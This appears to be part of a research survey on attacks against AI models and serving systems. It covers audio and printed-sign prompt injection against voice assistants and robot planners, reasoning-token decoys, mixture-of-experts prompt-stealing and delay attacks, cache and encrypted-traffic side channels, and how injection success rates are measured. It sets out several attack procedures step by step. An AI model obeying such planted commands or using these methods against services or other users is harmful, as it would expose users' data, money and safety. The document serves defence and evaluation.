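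The attacker cannot know what the user will ask about the recording, so the researchers prepared each recording with 100 different requests and tested it with 100 others. The intended misbehaviours ranged from denying that the model could hear anything to sending calendar entries to a stranger. Across 13 openly available models, the average success rate was between 79% and 96%, depending on the misbehaviour. Recordings prepared with only one request worked 18% to 65% of the time on new requests.

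In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined an attacker who plays a command while the user is speaking. They disguised the commands in ten ways and tested 11 models with simulated tools, feeding the sound files directly to the models. The table shows how often the models followed the attacker for five of the disguises and on average.

| Disguise | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3 Pro |
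|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 81.6% | 92.0% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 90.5% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 70.5% |
| Changed speed | 42.3% | 78.5% |
| Whisper | 5.8% | 16.0% |
| All ten disguises | 49.4% | 69.1% |

On average, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 3 Pro, probably in part because it understands difficult audio well. They succeeded least often against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (27.0%), but that model completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, so some of its apparent resistance may be poor comprehension.

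The attack was often noticeable because it disrupted the user's own task. On average, the models completed 76% of users' requests without an attack and 25% with one. But an action such as a payment may be hard to reverse by the time the user notices.

The researchers also tested the attack on a Doubao AI smartphone with 20 volunteers from their laboratory. Ultrasonic commands worked about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. In one demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location with the attacker by text message.

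### Signs that steer robots

Some experimental robots use a vision-language model to turn camera images into decisions such as "stop" or "turn left". Burbano and colleagues tested whether a printed sign could change these decisions. They assumed an attacker who cannot touch the robot or its software, but who knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can query the same model beforehand.

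A language model first proposed short phrases for the sign. The researchers then searched for the most effective combination of phrase and colours, using many pictures so that the sign would also work from new viewpoints. The wording mattered most. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, signs with good wording and colours succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for good wording in plain colours and 6.3% for poor wording in optimised colours.

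For the physical test, the researchers placed a small robotic car behind another vehicle, where the correct decision was to stop. They printed signs with instructions to go ahead and photographed the scene with the car's camera, varying the light and positions. The figures are the percentages of photos in which the model decided to drive on.

| Placement of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
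| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the vehicle ahead | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the vehicle and the danger of a collision, but the model still chose to go ahead because of the sign. In complete simulated flights, a sign diverted a drone to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

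The flights partly address an objection in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) that most earlier work tested only whether a model gave wrong answers to questions about a picture. The paper adds that carefully optimised signs are often impractical because a robot's viewpoint keeps changing.

Plain notes can work too, though less often. In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot arm's workspace with one of 20 short notes on the table. The model had to choose a fruit and put it in the blue basket. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never changed its choice, but those that imitated a system message or an operator's order succeeded 57% to 80% of the time with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the task was worded.

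In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The overall success rate is therefore roughly the chance that the model mentions the note multiplied by the chance that it then obeys:

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed when it did | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

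Qwen's result suggests that a model can read a note without obeying it. Covering all text in the picture before the model saw it stopped every attack, but would also keep a robot from reading the label on a medicine bottle. Burbano and colleagues point out that vehicles on public roads have to respond to strangers, such as road workers holding signs. Like a coding agent reading a bug report, the robot has to decide which of a stranger's instructions are appropriate.

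All the models in these two robot studies are at least a year old, so the rates may not apply to robots that use the leading models of late 2026.

### What attackers need, and what the attacks survive

Calculating small changes to an input normally requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and companies keep the weights of most leading models secret. Attacks that use readable or audible words don't need the weights, and some small changes calculated on an open model also work on a closed one.

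| Attack | Weights needed | Success on closed models | Conditions survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable sign | None | Yes | Printing, varied light and angle |
| Image scaling | None, but the resizing method must be known | Yes | The expected resizing |
| Small changes to an image | Those of a public encoder | Often for false recognition, unreliable for instructions | Screenshots, but often not real-world noise |
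| Small changes to sound | Those of the model or a close relative | Partly | Probably filtering and resampling |
| Command played over speech | None | Yes | Some background noise and distance |

An attacker often does not need the language model's weights because the encoder is a separate part. In *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023), Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh got around models' safety training with images computed from the vision encoder alone. Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial models without even knowing their encoders, using only public versions of CLIP, a widely used family of encoders.

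Researchers altered eight photographs of well-known historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news" and asked six models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%. In another test, with larger changes, five of six models mistook an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects for a prenatal supplement and said it was safe in pregnancy.

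These pictures contain no instructions. The models misidentified what the pictures showed and answered accordingly, so training a model to ignore planted commands would not help. Zhang and colleagues note that false recognition carries over between models much more consistently than hidden instructions do, perhaps because different encoders represent basic visual features in similar ways.

Transferable attacks are also improving. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five closed models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method.

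Chen and colleagues took audio recordings that had successfully attacked open models and tested them on commercial voice services from Microsoft and Mistral. When the service used a close relative of the open model, the attacks induced unauthorised tool calls 58% to 65% of the time. On a larger Mistral model with the same audio encoder but a different language model, the rate was 41%, and attempts to insert an exact web link worked 14% of the time. New recordings would probably succeed less often, since these had been chosen because they worked on the open models.

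Attacks that use large printed words are less fragile than those that make small changes to pixels, because the words remain legible in a poor photograph. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 98% with text on real objects, with little effect from changes in distance, viewpoint or lighting. Burbano and colleagues warn that small pixel changes often fail under real-world noise, although Zhang and colleagues found that theirs survived screenshots and common forms of image degradation. An image-scaling attack would probably fail if a messaging app had already resized the picture in a different way.

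Spoken commands work less often when the loudspeaker is farther away or off to one side. In Liu and colleagues' tests at half a metre, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker was directly in front of the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. Foreign-language commands still worked in 10 of 12 trials at two to five metres. Background speech can also trigger false alarms in the researchers' detector, which checks for a second voice giving instructions. It raised false alarms in at most 1.5% of tests with street, bus, station or park noise, but in 35% of those with noise from an office meeting.

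## What do reasoning models, mixture-of-experts models and shared caches expose?

Images and sound give outsiders new ways to put data into a model, but other recent changes create risks without adding a new kind of input. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, and shared caches reuse work the service has already done for someone else. These designs can let an outsider waste the service's money, slow it down for other users or learn something about what those users asked.

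### Reasoning models and planted puzzles

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Providers charge for the tokens in these steps but often hide them from the user. A hard question can take many times more reasoning tokens than an easy one, so an attacker could raise a user's bill by putting a hard question in a web page that the model reads.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, turned this into an attack, and a later revision of the paper adds models from 2026. The attack has four steps:

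1. The attacker chooses a type of puzzle that takes a model a long time.
2. A language model writes variations, and the attacker keeps the ones that use the most tokens.
3. The attacker adds a pretext for solving the puzzle without discussing it in the answer.
4. The attacker plants the result in a web page, document or software project that an AI application will read.

The user usually gets a normal answer to an ordinary question, but it takes longer and costs more. This is indirect prompt injection, but it works without access to private data or a way to send data out.

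Models can use more reasoning tokens on puzzles that people find easier. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a puzzle with many small, checkable steps leads a model to go back and try again. Most of their attacks used planning problems of this kind.

The table shows average reasoning tokens for two sets of factual questions, without and with a general-purpose decoy.

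| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) |

The 46-fold increase is large partly because the SQuAD questions needed very little thought. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on each of the study's five tasks, regardless of how many it normally needed. The number of added tokens is therefore a better guide to the damage than the fold increase.

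The answers almost never mentioned the puzzle. Accuracy on the factual questions usually changed by only a few percentage points, but Claude 3.7's accuracy on a set of murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, a drop that users might notice.

The extra cost is

**number of readings × extra tokens per reading × price per token**

Suppose an assistant that runs on GPT-5 reads a poisoned page 100,000 times in a month. The general-purpose decoy raises the token count from 560 to 3,610 each time, an increase of 3,050. At the $10 per million output tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5, the extra cost is $3,050. A decoy they optimised and fitted to the surrounding text pushed GPT-5 to 15,500 tokens, which would raise the extra cost to $14,940. At Claude Fable 5's price of $50 per million, the same number of tokens would cost $74,700. If the model produces 100 tokens a second, the 14,940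 extra tokens per reading would also make each user wait about two and a half minutes longer. The company running the assistant bears the cost if its users pay a flat subscription, while the attacker pays only to develop the decoy and publish the page.

The attack also worked on coding agents. With a decoy in a skill file, reasoning rose 12.7-fold in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 2.8-fold in Claude Code. The finished programs still passed all their tests. The figure for Claude Code understates the attack's effect, because its output tokens also rose, from 2,495 to 10,545, as the agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzle.

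Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. GPT-5 used 3,610 tokens under attack and the older o3-mini used 2,180, although both used about 560 on the same questions without the attack. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900 tokens under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

Three commercial and open-source detectors missed the decoys, which contain nothing that looks harmful. Having another model paraphrase the retrieved text worked better than the paper's verdict of "largely ineffective" suggests. On one set of problems, it cut reasoning to below the normal level for the general-purpose decoy and to 1.5 times the normal level for the fitted one, but accuracy fell from 60% to 50% and 40% respectively. A developer can also cap the number of reasoning tokens, which limits the loss, but the model may reach the cap before it answers. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting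 the budget from the user's question alone, so that retrieved text cannot raise it.

*CODE* (2026) later extended the idea to whole document collections. Its attack poisons a collection that an assistant searches and uses contradictions to prolong the model's reasoning.

### When an expert runs out of room

A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with several sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the best few. If x is the token's vector, the layer's output is

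**y = Σ gᵢ(x) · eᵢ(x)**

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, eᵢ is an expert's output and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it. The open model Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

Services usually process several users' requests together in a batch. In a model without experts, one request does not affect the results of another. Some mixture-of-experts systems break this separation by limiting how many tokens each expert accepts per batch:

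**capacity = k × C × (tokens in the batch) / (number of experts)**

Here k is the number of experts per token, and C is a margin for uneven demand. When an expert is full, the system may either drop further tokens, so that they skip that expert, or send them to a less suitable one. An attacker can exploit this by filling an expert that another user's request needs.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, demonstrated this by putting the prompt "1+1=" in a batch with seven prompts that they controlled. The batch had 96 tokens, and the model sent each token to two of its eight experts. With C at 1.6, each expert had room for 2 × 1.6 × 96 / 8 ≈ 38 tokens.

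At first the model's most likely answer was "2". The researchers made random changes to their own prompts and kept those that made that answer less likely. After about 60 rounds, their tokens filled one expert, the system dropped the victim's token from it, and "1" became the most likely answer.

In this toy experiment, the attackers controlled all the other prompts in the batch, knew the victim's prompt and always placed it last. The researchers also had to add a capacity limit to Mixtral, whose default version has none and so is not vulnerable. The attack failed when each expert had room for at least half the tokens in the batch. It also failed when the researchers randomised the order of the batch or made the choice of experts partly random.

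### Recovering another user's prompt

If one user's tokens can displace another's, the displacement can also reveal what the other user wrote. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, showed how this could work with expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the tokens it scores highest from the whole batch:

1. The attacker fills an expert with high-scoring tokens until one place remains.
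2. The attacker submits a guess at the next character of the victim's message. A correct guess gets the same score as the real character, so the two tie for the last place.
3. The attacker sends the batch twice, with the guess before the victim's message and then after it. In a tie, the order decides which token gets the place, so the output for the attacker's own text changes. A wrong guess produces no such change.
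4. The attacker adds the correct character to the known part of the message and moves on to the next.

The researchers recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages in full, with about 100 queries to the target model per character. The attack needs all of the following:

- The model must use expert-choice routing across different users' requests.
- The attacker must have a complete copy of the model.
- The attacker must control the order of requests in the batch.
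- The victim's message must appear in the same batch as the attacker's text again and again.
- The software must break ties in a predictable way.

The test was also very small. It used only the first two layers of a modified Mixtral, and each secret was a common English word spelled out in characters. The researchers rounded some of the model's numbers to create ties.

Scaling up the attack would be very hard, because the attacker has to work out which experts processed each token. With D layers and N experts per layer, there are up to 2^(D×N) possible paths. That is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, for two layers of eight experts, and 2²⁵⁶ for Mixtral's full 32 layers, which is far too many to search. Yona and colleagues say their attack is infeasible against real systems, although they expect better methods could reduce the work.

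Well-documented open models do not meet the conditions. Mixtral's default version has no capacity limit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a router that chooses experts for each token, rather than experts that choose tokens, and states that the model drops no tokens when it runs. Neither model is recent, and companies with closed models seldom publish their routing methods, so outsiders cannot rule out the problem everywhere. Keeping different users' tokens from competing for the same places in an expert would remove the problem.

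### Delays when every expert has room

Even in a system that never drops tokens, one user can delay another by creating a queue. Services often spread a model's experts over several graphics processors (GPUs), and all the GPUs must finish a layer before any can start the next. If most tokens go to experts on one GPU, the other GPUs have to wait for it.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, created such queues with requests that repeat a single token. The model represents each copy in almost the same way, so the router sends nearly all of them to the same few experts. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model. In the worst case, the busiest GPU receives

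**min(k, experts per GPU) / (k / number of GPUs)**

times its fair share of the work. For Mixtral on eight GPUs, each GPU holds one expert and each token uses two, so the limit is 1 / (2/8) = 4.

The researchers tested 13 open models on their own servers. They measured the wait for the first token of the answer, which is the delay a user notices most.

| Eight GPUs | Increase in the wait for the first token |
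|---|---|
| Half the requests in a batch are hostile | 7% to 65% |
| All the requests in a batch are hostile | 20% to 148% |

The first row shows the direct effect on users who share a batch with the attacker, and the second shows the effect on users waiting for the next batch. Spreading a model over more GPUs made the problem worse. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wait increased by 12% on eight GPUs and 53% on 32 when half the batch was hostile.

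On commercial services, hostile requests also took longer than normal ones of the same length. By cautious estimates, they took 1.5 to 4.7 times as long across eight models. The researchers sent requests slowly to avoid disrupting the services, so these figures measure the delay to the attacker's own requests, not to other customers' requests.

This attack is more realistic than the two before it, because anyone who can send requests can try it on a common type of system. But it causes only delay, and the attacker pays for every request unless the service is free. A service could screen for such repetitive text, although an attacker might find less obvious requests with the same effect. Placing the most affected experts on different GPUs helped in some configurations, but not for models that use only one expert per token.

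A supplier could build the same kind of delay into a model. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the router in a model offered for download. When a request contains a trigger, the altered router sends too much work to one GPU, which slows the whole service.

### What the choice of experts reveals

The router chooses experts based on the text, so a record of those choices can reveal the text. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder on records of the router's choices in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The decoder correctly identified 91.2% of the tokens in new 32-token passages from such records alone.

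This is less surprising given how much information the expert choices can hold. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b selects four of 32 experts, which gives 35,960 possible combinations, or about 15 bits. Across 24 layers, a full record could hold up to 363 bits per token, while picking one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. The real record holds much less than 363 bits because the information in different layers' choices overlaps, but it evidently still holds enough to identify tokens.

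An attacker has to obtain the record first. A dishonest company that runs part of a model for someone else could see it directly. *MoEcho* (2025) describes ways to infer the choices from hardware activity, but the attacker's program must run on the same physical machine as the victim's. Nuriyev and Kulp started from complete records and did not test long texts or other models. Their main advice is that operators should protect these records as carefully as the text.

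### Shared caches

Before answering, a model computes intermediate results for every token in the prompt. In most chat models, a token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it. The service can therefore store the results for the opening of one prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text. This technique, called prompt caching, shortens the wait for the first token of the answer.

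That time saving can create a side channel, a type of leak that the attack-surface measure described at the start doesn't count. If customers share a cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess and time the response. An unusually quick response suggests another customer recently sent the same text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for these second prompts with 250 for completely new prompts. They counted a difference only if chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

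Researchers found caching at eight providers. Seven of these shared a cache among all customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, customers shared a cache only for a model that converts text into lists of numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's Claude shared a cache only within a customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation said.

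The leak lets an attacker confirm a guess but is a poor way to read an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts token by token and failed because they could not reliably detect when one more token matched. Repeating the measurement did not help much, because each guess enters the cache and can speed up the next response. A realistic target would be a long standard form in which only a name or a diagnosis is unknown. Even then, the attacker would have to detect a timing difference caused by a few tokens.

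Giving each customer a separate cache stops the leak between customers. This should slow responses only slightly, because unrelated customers seldom send prompts with the same long opening. A provider can also delay cached responses to match the timing of uncached ones, but then users lose the faster responses. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI fixed its shared cache before the paper came out. The audit does not cover what providers do in late 2026.

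### Streamed answers and encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but preserves their length, apart from a fixed addition:

**size of encrypted data = size of original data + constant**

An internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network can record the size and timing of each packet without decrypting anything.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the traffic alone. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the models, on a scale where guessing scores about 50% and perfect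 separation scores 100%.

Someone watching a whole network would be looking for a rare topic, so McDonald and Bar Or assumed that only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms.

The data can't support the claim "without any false alarms". Even if the classifier had been right about all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 4,000. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce 2.5 false alarms and 0.2 correct detections, so only about 7% of the alarms would be right. McDonald and Bar Or also advise reading these projections conservatively, and they tested only one topic. However, more training data improved the classifiers, so a well-equipped observer might do better.

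They tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, served by OpenAI or Microsoft:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Timing still leaks |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in larger jumps |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

They chose this model for the comparison because it was hard to protect. Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most other models. They also think random padding lowers the score enough that the attack is probably no longer a practical risk with current methods.

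OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not respond. All the main measurements predate these fixes, so they describe how exposed users were in 2025, not the current state of those four services.

### Longer contexts, diffusion models and state-space models

A longer context lets a model read more outside text, which gives an attacker more places to plant malicious text. Longer prompts can also make the caching leak easier to exploit. Gu and colleagues could barely distinguish cached from new prompts when the prompts were very short, but could do so fairly reliably from about 1,000 tokens. Length made little difference to the routing attack, which concentrated the work on a few experts at every length from 100 to 16,384 tokens.

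A diffusion language model starts with masked or scrambled text and refines many tokens together over several passes. In many such models, each token can depend on those after it as well as those before. The simple prompt cache that Gu and colleagues studied would not work in these models, because changing the end of a prompt could change the results stored for its beginning. Designs that generate text block by block can reuse finished blocks, which could bring back the timing leak. Sending users whole blocks instead of single tokens should reveal less through packet sizes.

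A state-space model compresses what it has read into a summary of fixed size. A service could save that summary after a common prompt opening and reuse it, so a shared cache could leak in much the same way. The nearest evidence comes from Kimi-Linear, which uses both experts and a related method called linear attention. Hostile batches increased the wait for its first token by 28% to 29% on eight GPUs, but the delay arises in the experts.

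These expectations about diffusion and state-space models are inferences from their designs, as none of the experiments above tested a diffusion model or a pure state-space model. Other research on long contexts and diffusion models covers ways to bypass a model's refusals, which let a user misuse the model but give an outsider no new access to other users.

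## How often do the attacks succeed, and how often do they happen?

System cards, the documents in which developers report tests of their new models, now include success rates for prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives two rates for attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 5. In a test that replayed a fixed set of attacks, 0.4% of attempts succeeded, and in a test that used an automated attacker that had trained on the same scenarios, 90.93% did. Neither rate measures how often anyone attacks Claude in ordinary use.

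### What testers count

To calculate an attack success rate, testers have to decide what counts as an attempt and what counts as a success.

Some tests replay stored attacks. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but a model that resists the stored attacks may still follow a new one. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. Many tests fall in between. For its coding test, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from the AI security-testing company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the newest ones. Shade has therefore adapted to the tasks but not to the model under test, and an attacker who could also practise on that model might do better.

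The success rate depends on whether a partial result counts. In the WebMCP experiments with both defences on, most attacks led to a call to the hostile tool, but none led to a theft.

Testers also choose whether to test the model alone or the whole product. Anthropic tested browsing in 110 simulated environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%). None succeeded with auto mode, which adds a filter on incoming text and a check on outgoing actions. The result without safeguards is more useful to developers who build on the model without them, and the result with auto mode is more useful to users who have it on.

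A product may answer some requests with a model other than the one it is named after. In June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) cited an attack success rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 in a coding test, taken from that model's system card. The September card gives 9.70%. Fable 5 has a classifier that sends requests related to hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic counted those answers for the first time in September. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests in the coding test, so the new figure reflects what users would get but is weak evidence about Fable 5 itself. Opus 4.8's own rate was only 2.09% in June, so the switch doesn't fully explain the rise, and the attacker or the test conditions probably changed as well.

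To explain such a change, a tester has to vary one thing at a time. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose a method that isolates variables in this way and uses an adaptive attacker.

### One attempt or two hundred

A low success rate offers less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The formula for an agent that reads many outside items also applies to repeated attempts. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

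**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

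An attacker can spread the attempts across many people. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, where each recipient's assistant may read it. If the attack had a 0.1% chance of succeeding in each inbox, the attacker would have a 63% chance of taking over at least one assistant.

But real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the model operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If attempts were independent, eight would be enough to raise the chance to 79%, and 200 would make a success almost certain.

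The likely reason is that the scenarios differed in difficulty. Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. If the February test had the same number, Shade or a similar attacker broke 11 of them and failed 200 times in a row on each of the other three. An average of 17.8% is compatible with such a split. As a simpler example, if ten of 40 scenarios broke on 10% of attempts and the other 30 never broke, the average rate would be 2.5%. The formula would then give a 99.4% chance of success within 200 attempts, but the attacker would only ever break a quarter of the scenarios.

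In the September results, too, success varied by scenario. Five of 2,800 attempts to attack Opus 5 through the computer screen succeeded, all in a single scenario. In the coding test, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the 40 coding scenarios had been equally hard, 200 attempts at each should have broken them all, but 13 were never broken.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so the formula may give too low a figure. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Published rates over 200 attempts are therefore closer to stress-test results than to a forecast of an ordinary user's risk.

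The formula also helps interpret tests in which every attack fails. If *n* independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 0.27% for the 1,100 failed attempts against Fable 5.1 in auto mode and 0.05% for the 6,000 failed emails in the public challenge that Willison described. A true rate of 0.27% would still give an attacker about a 42% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, so 1,100 failures can't rule out that a determined attacker would succeed.

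### How the early yardsticks aged

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became a standard early test for agents. It had 97 tasks, such as managing email and making bank transfers, and 629 security test cases. In a public competition in 2025, people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 (roughly 3%) succeeded. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences they tested, although most of those defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations ("What reduces the exposure, and at what cost?").

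Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) drops two of the company's older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too close to the maximum. Gray Swan deals with this by holding regular public competitions and adding the best new attacks to its benchmark.

Competitors tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to look worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not included. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but none of those models has faced attacks written specifically for it.

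### Results from autumn 2026

The Gray Swan benchmark comes closest to a comparison across companies. Gray Swan built it with the UK's AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several model developers. Anthropic used a version with 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. The attackers' goals include stealing data, destroying files and making payments. OpenAI used a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

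| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. The attack success rate for Fable 5.1 on a single attempt was 0.1%. It was most vulnerable when operating a computer through the screen, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

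Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in good scores, and Gray Swan works with the companies whose models it tests. The test conditions also differed. OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic turned off its prompt-injection filters but kept the classifiers that switch some requests to Opus 4.8. The missing filters should have made Claude's results worse, so they can't explain its lead. The figure for Google's Gemini comes from a competitor, and Anthropic did not know whether Google's public service had extra safeguards.

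OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August results for the GPT-5.6 models. Direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

GPT-6 Astra cut the indirect rate to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement on Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, converting the 15-attempt figures to single attempts with the formula gives about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, only a 3.5-fold improvement. The conversion is rough, but training against GPT-Red would be expected to produce a gap in this direction if it helps most against attacks that resemble GPT-Red's. Gray Swan's outside test is therefore the better guide to how Astra would perform against an unfamiliar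 attacker.

A later release can also be weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, covers two other models in the GPT-6 family. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, almost 14 times the rate for Astra. At that rate, an attacker making 24 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

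Both companies have since released newer models, so the September results no longer describe their latest ones. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the tests of Anthropic's successor to Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

Anthropic also ran a new version of Shade on the coding test, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 scenarios. The table shows in brackets the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. "Probes" are filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. All the models had reasoning turned on.

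| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The rate for Opus 5 rose 34-fold with no change to the model or the scenarios, so its low rate in the first column reflected the earlier attacker's limits more than the model's strength. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but worse against the stronger one, so a buyer who compared the two models on only one test could draw the wrong conclusion.

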